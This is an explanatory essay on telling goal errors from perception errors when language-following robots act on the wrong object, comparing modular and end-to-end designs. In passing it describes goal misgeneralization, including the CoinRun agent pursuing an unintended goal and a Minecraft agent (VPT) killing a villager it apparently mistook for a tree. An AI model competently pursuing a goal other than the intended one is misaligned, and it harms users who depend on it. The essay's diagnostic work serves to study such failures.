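# Finding the source of wrong-object errors in modular and end-to-end robots

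## What a referent error is and how language-following robots are built

A referent error occurs when a robot that follows spoken or written instructions acts on something other than the thing the instruction refers to. For example, someone asks a household robot for the red mug, and it takes a red bowl from the shelf and brings it to them. The robot reached, gripped and delivered successfully, but with the wrong object.

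Several faults can lead to that same delivery. The robot may have misread the instruction. In a case from *NarrativeFlow* (2026), a model told to place a spatula just behind an eggplant produced the motion for grasping the eggplant. Or a planning step may have named the wrong object. In one failure from *FIT-MAC* (2026), a detector found the candidate bowls on a table, and a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text together) then chose the bowl next to the ramekin, although the instruction specified the one next to the cookie box. The controller grasped the bowl that the model had chosen.

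The detector can be at fault. Sui, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Grounding to Manipulation*, found that Grounding DINO, which searches an image for objects matching a free-text description, constantly mistook a screwdriver for a marker. The movement can also be at fault, even when the system has chosen the right object. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, added a small constant offset to each motion command of a simulated arm, the hand drifted away from the bottle of orange juice that the system had correctly targeted. On a crowded shelf, such a drift could close the gripper on the target's neighbour.

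### Referents, grounding and two kinds of robot

The referent of a phrase is the thing in the scene that the phrase picks out, so the referent of "the red mug" is one particular mug. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) explains that people often single out objects with an adjective and a noun, and that a robot needs information about colour and shape from its camera to follow such phrases. Phrases such as "the mug next to the kettle" also require the robot to know how objects relate to one another.

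Grounding means connecting a word or phrase to the thing it refers to. In *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), the core problem is to locate an object given an image and an expression that may be ambiguous. If there are two red mugs on the shelf, for example, a request for "the red mug" has no single correct referent. Grounding uses both the words and the image, so an error can start in the processing of either.

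A modular pipeline has separate parts for language, perception, planning and control, which pass readable outputs to one another. If asked for the red mug, such a robot might extract the phrase "red mug", pass it to a detector that returns a labelled box, compute a grasp for whatever is in the box, and send the grasp to a motor controller. SayCan, which picks from a repertoire of learned skills, is a well-known example. According to Sui and colleagues, the design's main attraction is that an engineer can inspect the detections, and its main weakness is that a wrong detection passes to the later parts uncorrected.

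An end-to-end policy is one trained network that maps camera images and an instruction to motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own joint state at time t, and Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions. The formula does not require the network to produce a box around the mug, or the word "mug", before moving the arm.

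A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. Its developers take a network that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further to output robot actions, in the hope that what it learned about mugs, for example, will carry over to controlling a robot arm. Modular and end-to-end designs overlap. One VLA, π0.5, writes a short text subtask before it acts, and some researchers also use the term VLA for hierarchies of separately trained models that pass each other readable instructions. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that such text can be incorrect or go unused when the robot acts.

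### Goal misgeneralization and the CoinRun agent

The AI safety paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways that agents that learn from reward can fail when conditions differ from training. In a capability failure, the agent's skills break down, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

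Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a capability failure, by contrast, the character dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

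Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing had forced the agent to learn one rather than the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The team also tested another explanation, that the agent had learned to seek the wall beside the coin. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

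Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. Compute its probability on the assumption that the policy is an "agent" pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and again on the assumption that it is a "device" following some rule with no goal behind it, averaged over possible rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

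P_agent(τ) > P_device(τ).

The definition classified policies as intended in a small gridworld, where the sums are tractable. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorized a single route and wandered when its starting point moved.

Robots can similarly retain some grasping skill while losing the link between a name and its object. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained a small VLA called SmolVLA to pick up a named object from among five on a simulated table. During training, each object appeared in only three of five regions. When tested with objects in those familiar regions, the robot grasped something in 57% of trials and the named object in 44%. With objects in their two held-out regions, it still grasped something in 31% of trials, but the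 named object in 0%.

### Why the red bowl fits neither category

A robot that brings a red bowl when asked for a red mug may have been trying to fetch anything red, or it may have been trying to fetch a mug and mistaken the bowl for one. The error resembles goal misgeneralization because the robot moved purposefully, and its goal was apparently the bowl. The nearest parallel is an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, matching the colour but not the shape, much as the robot did. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines rather than gems. In the kitchen, we know from the speaker's request that the robot should have brought a mug, but not which of the two errors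 it made.

The two categories were never meant to separate those possibilities. In their definition about goals, Langosco and colleagues include a remark about perception, writing that the CoinRun agent "might not recognize the coin" in its new position. In their conference slides, they illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view they had corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced another example by flipping an agent's view upside down, which left it stuck. In both examples, a fault in what the agent sees leads to helpless behaviour, and it is classed as a capability failure because of that behaviour.

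An agent that misrecognizes an object can still act competently. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined VPT, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and usually begins by chopping down a tree. They placed a villager in brown clothes under green leaves and kept it from walking away. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death. The researchers say that VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk, and they classify this as goal misgeneralization. If they are right about the mistake, VPT still had its usual goal of chopping down a tree, and the error was in recognition.

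Shah and colleagues offer a stricter test that seems to help, but it does not separate two possible causes of the red-bowl robot's error. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they treat it as capable if a little tuning would make it perform well. A robot that cannot tell mugs from bowls would then have a capability failure, even if it moved well. If a few extra demonstrations corrected the red-bowl robot, they may have taught it that "mug" excludes bowls, or they may have improved its ability to detect handles. The test would give the same result in both cases. Shah and colleagues also state that their definition does not require the model to have any internal representation of a goal, so it was not designed to identify what the robot took the bowl to be.

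### Localization and classification

Two questions about the red bowl therefore need separate answers. The first is localization, or finding which component, or which pathway inside a network, would have prevented the error if corrected. The second is classification, or deciding what kind of error it was. A system makes a goal error when it represents the scene correctly but pursues the wrong target, and a perception error when it pursues the right target but misidentifies or mislocates it. Some faults are neither, such as when a biased motor makes the arm drift off course even though the system has the right target and perceives it correctly.

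Answering the first question may not answer the second. The error in the *FIT-MAC* failure is easy to localize. The detector had found the bowls and the controller grasped the one it was given, so the error arose when the vision-language model chose among them. The modular design can't narrow the search further, because that model processes the instruction and the image in a single step. It may have mishandled the words "next to the cookie box", which would be a goal error, or mislocated the cookie box, which would be a perception error.

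Benchmarks for end-to-end policies often make a coarser distinction. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores whether the arm reaches the requested object separately from whether it lifts it. On a task with three objects of the same category that differ in colour, size, shape or material, π0.5 reached the right one in 81% of episodes and lifted it in 62%. The benchmark counts a reach toward a distractor as a failure of instruction grounding and a failed lift of the right object as a failure of control. This helps locate errors by separating wrong choices from control failures, but the grounding category still includes both misread words and misseen objects.

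Labels in published error analyses reflect the same difficulty. *NarrativeFlow* classified the eggplant error as a multimodal language comprehension error. *Distracted Robot* (2025) attributed a similar error, in which a robot grasped a screwdriver instead of the spoon its task called for, to visual confusion. Either label may be correct, but an observer would have seen only that both robots went for the wrong object.

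### Why the answer matters

Goal errors and perception errors call for different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model would normally help, but if the second is biased, the same improvement may do harm because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Likewise, a better gripper would make the red-bowl robot deliver bowls more reliably.

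*RoboThink* makes a related comparison between wrong goals and faulty movements. When the robot had been set to fetch cream cheese and the user wanted milk, a corrected instruction could rescue the task, provided the robot first retraced its motion to a familiar position. Zhang and colleagues report success in 91% to 100% of episodes with misheard or changed requests. When the arm drifted randomly, adding a correction to the prompt of an ordinary policy cut its success from 42% to 16%. A perception error needs a different remedy, such as a second camera angle or a better detector, because repeating "the red mug" gives no new information to a robot that is already looking for a mug and has identified the wrong object as one.

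Knowing the cause of the error also helps predict what the robot will do next. Suppose a red plate is beside the red mug on the shelf, with both in clear view. A robot whose goal has become "bring something red" may well bring the plate, and better lighting will not prevent this. If the robot originally failed because the mug's handle faced away from the camera, turning the mug should fix the problem, and the robot should be unlikely to bring the plate. A robot that has learned to reach for one spot on the shelf will reach there again, whatever object is there.

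## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a wrong goal from a wrong percept

A person watching the robot carry a red bowl across the kitchen sees only its movements. Those movements depend both on what the robot is trying to fetch and on how it represents the shelf:

a = f(g, b)

Here a is the action, g is the goal and b is the belief, the robot's estimate of which objects are where. Even an observer who knew f exactly would have one equation with two unknowns, g and b.

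Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model such choices with a utility U for each outcome and a probability p(s) for each state s that the world might be in. For a single-step choice, the probability of taking action a is

C(a) ∝ exp(α · EU[a]), with EU[a] = Σₛ p(s) U(s, a),

where α controls how reliably the agent picks the best option.

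A robot faces a shelf with a mug on the left and a bowl on the right, and is 90% sure which is which. If it identifies both objects correctly but has the wrong goal, valuing a bowl at 1 and a mug at 0, reaching right has an expected utility of 0.9 and reaching left 0.1. If it has the correct goal, valuing a mug at 1 and a bowl at 0, but mistakes each object for the other, the expected utilities are the same. The robot therefore reaches right equally often in both cases (98% of the time with α = 5), so even a thousand repeats of the trial would not tell them apart.

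People's choices are ambiguous in the same way. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, someone takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café. The neighbourhood's noodle shop is closed. They may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, finds the problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split K dollars and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish player can offer an even split, which experimenters often took as evidence of a taste for fairness. This happens if the player thinks the chance of acceptance is c/(K − c) for an offer c of up to half the money. The expected payoff is then (K − c) · c/(K − c) = c, which rises until the offer reaches half. Manski combines two sets of preferences, one selfish and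 one fair, with three sets of expectations, and four of the six combinations produce an even split.

An observer who is wrong about an agent's beliefs will also get its goal wrong. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and who believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back in on the right. The person therefore prefers a path leading left. An observer who assumes the person knows that the grid has no such shortcut will infer that the person values something at the left edge. An engineer who assumes that a robot's camera and detector work could similarly conclude that the robot wants bowls.

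### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Watching the robot in more settings helps with some kinds of ambiguity. Moving the coin in CoinRun, for example, separated two goals that had produced the same behaviour in training. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation is not enough when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

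They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule giving the agent's action in every state. An observer who knows the whole policy must find a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. If a robot always fetches the bowl, its behaviour is therefore compatible with it wanting bowls, mugs or nothing at all.

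Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour determines the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each state with a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward.

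Reversing the sign of the reward causes similar trouble. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the opposite but plans against its own goals, so it behaves identically. The minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the agent's particular biases. The formal results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Someone could design a language in which the preferred explanation has the shortest program.

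They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or how it reasons, which observation alone cannot supply. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise states that any algorithm that infers goals from behaviour needs a model of how an agent's policy relates to its reward. Langosco and colleagues include such a model in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization.

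### What carries over to beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as a form of irrationality, so their planner includes any mistake the agent makes about the scene. A robot that wants the mug but mistakes the bowl for one can therefore be described as a reward paired with a planner. Swapping "mug" and "bowl" in both the goal and the belief leaves the robot's movements unchanged, just as reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner would. The swap is short to describe, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

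The theorem does not fully apply here because it allows planners that ignore the reward. If we assume that the robot pursues its goal sensibly given its beliefs, fewer explanations fit its behaviour. Its beliefs come through a camera, so they should change with lighting, angle and distance, while its goal should change with the instruction. The theorem also assumes an observer who sees only behaviour, whereas engineers can inspect the messages between a robot's parts and often know what data it learned from.

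Marklund and Van Roy show how much the right assumptions can achieve. They score a short path as

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T),

where r is the reward along the way and V is the person's estimate, possibly mistaken, of what will follow from the final state. Their theorem needs two axioms: that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person prefers one short path to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following it. Any r and V that reproduce all the person's choices between short paths will then give a reward function that matches the person's real preferences, even if their beliefs are false. This takes a large set of comparisons, and one delivery of a red bowl provides very little of it.

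### Three tests and their limits

A closer view, a correction from the user and a change in the objects' positions can each help separate the explanations, provided a new view changes only the robot's beliefs and new words change only its goal. The table also includes a robot that has learned to reach for one spot.

| Change | Wrong goal | Wrong percept | Learned position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera moves closer to both objects | Takes the bowl again | Takes the mug, if the poor view caused the error | Reaches for the same spot |
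| The user repeats "the red mug" | Takes the mug, if it had misread the request | Takes the bowl again | Reaches for the same spot |
| The mug and bowl trade places | Follows the bowl | Follows the bowl, unless the old position hid its shape | Reaches for the same spot |

Researchers have given closer views to vision-language models that answer questions about images. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) points out that if a separate program crops the image, a better answer could mean either that the crop helped the model to detect a small detail or that it showed the model which part of the image the question was about. The researchers therefore also chose crops using the model's own attention and gradients, which indicate the parts of the image that most affect its answer. An improvement with these crops would suggest that the model had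 located the right region but could not make out the detail. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that cropping made two such models significantly more accurate on questions about fine detail, with no further training and no loss on images with mostly large objects.

According to *LookWise* (2026), forced cropping can add distracting local detail and lead a model to a wrong answer. If the robot changes its choice after a closer view, engineers should check that the same view doesn't disrupt trials it originally got right. If it still takes the bowl, its goal may be wrong, or it may have learned to count bowls as mugs, which a better view would not correct.

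When correcting the robot, the user should repeat the name without pointing or saying "the one on the left", because telling the robot where to reach could correct the error under either explanation. Repeating the name may still not separate the two, since a goal built in by training, such as fetching anything red, may persist just as a perception error would. Asking for the red bowl instead can help. A robot that has confused the two objects should bring the mug, whereas one with a fixed preference for bowls should bring the bowl. However, a robot that accepts both names for the bowl would also bring the bowl.

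Moving the objects is better at showing whether a robot has learned a position than at separating a wrong goal from a wrong percept. The test matters most when each training instruction always came with the same layout, because the policy could then have learned to treat the words as a cue for a memorized motion. If a robot asked for the mug follows the bowl to its new place, its goal may be the bowl, or it may be misidentifying the bowl as the mug.

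Both faults can also occur together. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key, including ones it had no use for. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent seems to have had the wrong goal and to have treated pictures of keys it already held as keys still to collect.

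### When an interface record settles the matter

Manski's remedy for ambiguous choices is to also ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. A modular robot produces similar data as it runs, because its modules pass on phrases and labelled boxes. These interface records can show whether the goal or the percept was wrong, but only under three conditions.

The symbols in the record must have a meaning that does not depend on the module that writes them. The label "mug" on the bowl can be false only because English speakers determine what counts as a mug. If "mug" meant "whatever makes this detector output the word mug", the label would be correct by definition, and no record could reveal a perception error.

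Giving a module a familiar name does not satisfy this condition. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that check a sentence against a pair of images by running a short program of learned modules, such as "find dogs" followed by "filter black". The researchers trained the modules only on whether the final answer was correct, then compared each module's output with boxes that people had drawn. One network was right 71.2% of the time, but its "find" module scored just 0.12 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, when 0.89 was achievable. In one example, "find" missed a dog because it was already filtering by colour.

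Pretraining "find" and "filter" and hiding irrelevant words from the modules raised the score for "find" to 0.52, but accuracy fell to 68.7%. An open-vocabulary detector has an advantage because its developers train it directly to match descriptions to boxes.

Later stages must also act only on the record. If the controller receives the full camera image along with the box, it may choose a different object from the one in the box. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar bypass in a counting module that received the image features directly. It sometimes gave the correct count even though the output of "find" was meaningless. When they replaced this module with one that only added up the probabilities from "find", the score for "find" rose from 0.12 to 0.31.

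The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its movements and another, the "critic", that learned to estimate future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but the agent ran through the wall when it could. Anyone who took the critic's output to show the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop beside the wall.

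Information can also slip through the record itself. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine networks that predict named concepts before giving an answer. They point out that a component that predicts a concept such as "red" may encode much else, and in the worst case the entire image. To prevent this, they require that once the concept C is known, the component Z carries no further information about the input X:

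I(Z; X | C) = 0.

A long vector of numbers can carry much more extra information than a single word. A modular robot can break the condition more simply, by sending the user's original sentence to the controller along with the stated target.

Finally, the robot must write the record before it acts. Once the gripper is holding the bowl, a module could label it "bowl" just by looking at it, but that accurate label would not show what the robot had been looking for when it reached out. Writing the record first is still not enough, because the robot might ignore it. Similarly, people who state their expectations in a survey before making a choice may not choose accordingly.

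When all three conditions hold, we can compare the phrase with the request and the box with the phrase. If the user asked for the red mug and the language module wrote "red mug", but the detector put its box around the bowl, the robot made a perception error. If the phrase was "red bowl" and the box was around the bowl, it made a goal error. If the phrase was "red bowl" but the box was around the mug, the two errors cancelled out and the user received the right object, so an observer would have counted the attempt as a success. We cannot identify the error from a box without a phrase, so the *FIT-MAC* failure, where one model processed the instruction and image together, remained ambiguous.

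### The same ambiguity inside the detector

The strongest objection to this solution is that it may only move the problem of telling a wrong goal from a wrong percept into the detector. An open-vocabulary detector is a learned map from words to pixels. If it labels a bowl "mug", its concept of a mug may be too broad, or its view of this bowl may have been poor.

Philosophers have a version of this puzzle, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a symbol in someone's mind that dogs may trigger, but so may a fox in poor light. We could say that the symbol means "dog" and the person mistook the fox for a dog, or that it means "dog or fox" and the person made no mistake. One proposal is to look at what triggers the symbol under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view.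 If foxes still trigger it then, perhaps the person never had a symbol for dogs alone. Fodor objected that even if the symbol means "dog" in good light, we need a reason to think it means the same in bad light.

That objection has less force for a detector. The philosophical theories try to explain how thoughts get their meaning without relying on social convention, but the detector's label is an English word whose meaning English speakers have already settled. The label "mug" on a bowl is therefore false in any lighting. Why the detector produced that label remains a factual question.

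This question is also smaller than the original one because it doesn't involve the instruction or the arm. Engineers can test the detector alone on thousands of images, changing the words while keeping the picture fixed, or the reverse. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DSAA*, gave Grounding DINO a picture of a black dog. It accepted the descriptions "black dog" and "black object" and rejected "green object", but confidently accepted "green dog". The detector could evidently distinguish the dog's colour from green, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the word "dog" had outweighed the colour.

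Their repair supports this diagnosis. They kept the detector frozen and trained small additions that strengthen descriptive words as the detector processes the text. The average score on a benchmark of detailed descriptions rose by 20.5 points on a 100-point scale. The additions also learned from difficult examples in the benchmark's training set, so some of the gain may come from those examples.

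Engineers could test the detector on the same image of the red bowl with the prompts "red mug", "mug", "red object" and "bowl". If the detector matches the bowl to "red mug" but not to "mug", the word "red" probably caused the error. If it also matches the bowl to "mug", they can try other bowls and clearer views.

Errors about colour or material may be more common than confusion between mugs and bowls. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review of vision-language detectors, found that they distinguish categories more reliably than attributes. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the detector Detic scored 69.7 on the easiest level of the benchmark and 11.5 on the hardest, where the wrong descriptions differ only slightly from the right one.

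Testing a detector alone still requires reliable annotations. Yen (2026), in *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, had a language model name the objects in 5,000 images and a detector find them, then compared the boxes with human annotations from COCO, a standard image collection that covers 80 categories. The boxes matched an annotated object 80.9% of the time when the name was one of those categories and 31.0% when it was not. Many of the mismatches seem to reflect missing annotations rather than the detector's lack of less common concepts. When people inspected samples of the 12,139 unmatched boxes, they judged that between about two thirds and just over three quarters contained real objects that COCO had not annotated, such as a trash can and a pair of gloves.

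In Yen's data, the match rate for names within COCO's categories rose with box size, from 71.7% for the smallest boxes to 94.7% for the largest. The detector's vocabulary included these names, so the misses among small boxes more likely came from a poor view of the objects than from missing concepts.

The reply therefore works for locating the error. If the phrase is correct and the box is wrong, the error is in the detector, and further tests can often narrow the cause. The reply works only partly for classifying the error. In the "green dog" case, the detector received the right phrase and chose the wrong object, so the robot's records would show a perception error, but the fault was in how the detector handled the words. If a detector labels every bowl a mug, even up close and in good light, we could say that it misperceives bowls or that it has the wrong concept of a mug. Either way,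 we would expect the same errors and fix them by training the detector on more labelled examples of mugs and bowls.

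## Where each design records the object it has chosen

An engineer can compare a request with a phrase, and the phrase with a box, only if the robot produces both the phrase and the box. Some robots produce both, some only a phrase, and some neither. The four designs below range from a modular robot from 2022 that scores written descriptions of its skills to an end-to-end policy that can go straight from camera images to motion. For each design, we ask where the robot chooses an object, whether it records that choice, and whether a later part could still act on a different object.

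### SayCan: a score for every skill

SayCan and Code as Policies both date from 2022 and use language models that are now outdated, but they remain clear examples of two ways to record a choice of object. When *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, language models could already write plausible plans but had no information about the room the robot was in. If a user had spilled a drink, a model might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that had none.

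SayCan prevents this by giving the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". The language model, PaLM, does not write a plan freely. It computes p(ℓ | i), the probability that a description ℓ is the right next step for the instruction i. A second network, the value function, estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete that skill from its current state s. The robot then runs the skill π with the highest product:

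π* = argmax p(c | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

It adds the description of that skill to the language model's prompt and scores the whole list again, until the option "done" wins.

Ahn and colleagues trained the value function by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, so its output approximates the skill's chance of success. For picking skills, they rescaled the raw values so that 0.2 became 0 and 0.5 became 1. A picking skill with a raw value of 0.2 or less therefore scores zero, and the robot will not choose it however well it fits the request.

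Engineers can save these scores at every step. Google Research published the leading candidates for several requests in an online demonstration. When a user had spilled orange soda and wanted something to clean it up, "find a sponge" scored 1.00 and "find an orange soda" scored 0.14. The list shows which object the robot chose and which came second.

Suppose now that a user asks for the red mug. The numbers in this table are invented.

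| Skill | Language score | Feasibility score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red mug | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Pick up the red bowl | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The language model scores the mug much higher than the bowl, but the robot picks up the bowl. Someone who saw only the delivery might blame the language model, but the saved scores would show otherwise. They would not fully explain the error, though, because the mug's feasibility score of 0.10 could have two causes. The value function may have failed to detect the mug, which would be a perception error. Or it may have detected the mug at the back of the shelf and correctly estimated that the robot would probably fail to grasp it. In that case both networks worked correctly, and the error comes from the formula, which lets an easy grasp make up for a poor match with the request.

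The language score can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with what the user meant. Ahn and colleagues found that if the prompt's examples mention one object too often, such as apples, the scores for that object become unreliable. Misspelling a skill's description, or writing "a" where "an" belongs, could also distort its score.

### What happens inside a SayCan skill

Once SayCan has chosen the skill "pick up the apple", a trained network takes in a camera image and an encoding of that description and outputs arm movements. SayCan does not need to put a box around the apple. The robot can therefore pick up the wrong object even when the description is correct.

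The robot uses two networks for picking, which Ahn and colleagues trained separately. The value function, which supplies the feasibility score, learned largely in simulation and receives full-size images. The network that moves the arm learned by imitating successful attempts, including 68,000 demonstrations by people steering real robots, and receives images at half that size. The value function could give "pick up the apple" a high score because it detected the apple, and the other network could then move the arm toward an orange.

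The saved scores would show that the robot had chosen the right skill, so the error must have arisen later, but not whether the network had mishandled the word "apple" or misidentified the orange. The modular robot in effect contains a small end-to-end policy, so it has the same problem of telling a goal error from a perception error.

The network does at least depend on the description, because it never receives the user's original sentence. When Ahn and colleagues removed the language model and gave the full instruction directly to the network that moves the arm, it completed none of the 101 tasks.

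Other skills are easier to inspect. The team assumed that the robot already knew where objects were, so "find an apple" sends it to stored coordinates. If someone has moved the apple, an engineer can check the coordinates and see that they are wrong. The robot puts objects down with a scripted motion.

SayCan's list of completed steps is less reliable than its scores. After the robot runs "pick up the apple", SayCan adds that description to the prompt whether the gripper holds an apple, an orange or nothing. The language model then plans the next step as if the robot had succeeded. Only the value function's next scores can reveal the problem. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan does not easily recover when a skill fails despite a high score.

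The open-source version of SayCan works with coloured blocks and bowls on a simulated table. Its picking network, CLIPort, has no value function, so the developers used an open-vocabulary detector called ViLD to provide the feasibility score. This score is easier to interpret because it indicates whether an object is present, rather than how easy it would be to grasp. But CLIPort predicts where to pick and place separately, so the arm may not go to the blue block even if ViLD detects it correctly.

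### Code as Policies: an object named in a program

Later in 2022, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues) had a language model write a short Python program for each instruction. The prompt lists the functions the program may call, gives some worked examples, and ends with the user's instruction as a comment. The model writes the code beneath the comment, and the robot runs it.

Two of the functions matter most for finding referent errors. One, `get_pos`, takes an object's name and returns its position, using an open-vocabulary detector. The other, `put_first_on_second`, picks up one object and places it on another. The following program is an invented example that uses both:

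```
objs = ['red mug', 'blue mug', 'red bowl', 'kettle', 'tray']  # 1
# put the mug closest to the kettle on the tray.
mugs = ['red mug', 'blue mug']                                # 2
spots = np.array([get_pos(m) for m in mugs])                  # 3
gaps = np.sum((spots - get_pos('kettle'))**2, axis=1)         # 4
target = mugs[np.argmin(gaps)]                                # 5
put_first_on_second(target, 'tray')                           # 6
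```

A referent error could enter at any of the numbered lines:

- Line 1 lists the objects on the table. In the team's tabletop demonstrations, people supplied these names in advance, so an object they left out would be unavailable to the program.
- Line 2 contains the language model's decision about which objects are mugs. Including the red bowl here would be a goal error if the detector and the list were both correct.
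- Line 3 asks the detector where each mug is. If it returns the position of the bowl for "red mug", that is a perception error.
- Line 4 locates the kettle and measures its distance from each mug. The detector could misplace the kettle, or the language model could write the wrong formula.
- Line 5 selects the mug with the smallest distance. If the language model had written `argmax` instead of `argmin`, the robot would fetch the mug farthest from the kettle, which is a goal error.
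- Line 6 gives the picking routine a name rather than the position found in line 3. The routine has to locate the object again, and it could find a different one.

Lines 4 and 5 turn the phrase "closest to the kettle" into arithmetic on positions. An engineer can check the positions against the table and the arithmetic against the request. This avoids the ambiguity of the *FIT-MAC* failure, in which a single model handled both the spatial phrase and the image.

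Writing the relation as code also seems to reduce errors. Liang and colleagues gave language models the positions of blocks and bowls as text, so no detector was involved, and asked 28 questions such as which block was closest to the blue bowl. Direct answers were correct 39% of the time, compared with 68% when the model reasoned step by step in words and 96% when it wrote code.

Anyone who reads the code can see its mistakes. One example in the team's prompt is a request for the block closest to the blue bowl, but the only bowls in the list of objects above it are white and yellow. A similar mismatch inside a neural network would be much harder to notice.

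The program does not show what happens inside the detector. Liang and colleagues found that MDETR, one of the detectors they used, located blocks more reliably when the program used the word "square" rather than "block". A program could therefore use the right English word and still get the wrong position. The tabletop system also required every object to have a unique name, because the team had no good way to track identical objects between detections. With two red mugs on the table, the name "red mug" would not record which one the robot had chosen.

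Explanations that the language model writes afterwards are weaker evidence than the program itself. In one of the team's examples, a robot moves until it detects a banana, and the user asks why it stopped. The language model responds with a line of code that makes the robot say it saw a banana. The model inferred this fixed text from the earlier program, so the robot would say the same thing if the detector had mistaken a lemon for a banana.

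### TiPToP: boxes and a goal from one call

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent modular robot, built from pretrained models and a motion planner without training it on any robot data. The robot records much more about the chosen object than SayCan does. In one example, it is told to "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" when facing two packets of those crackers, several similar snacks and a can of Sprite.

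The robot takes a pair of images with a stereo camera on its wrist and processes them in two parallel branches. In the first, one model estimates the distance to each visible surface to produce a 3D point cloud, and another proposes grasps for whatever is in the scene. This branch does not use the instruction, so its proposals include grasps on the trays and the can.

The second branch sends an image and the instruction to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model. The model returns labelled boxes around the objects, along with a goal written in symbols:

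On(crackers_left, tray_left) ∧ On(crackers_right, tray_right)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the goal is to have one packet on each tray. A segmentation model then traces the outline of the object in each box. The robot uses the outlines to split the point cloud into separate objects, builds a rough solid shape for each, and assigns every proposed grasp to the nearest object.

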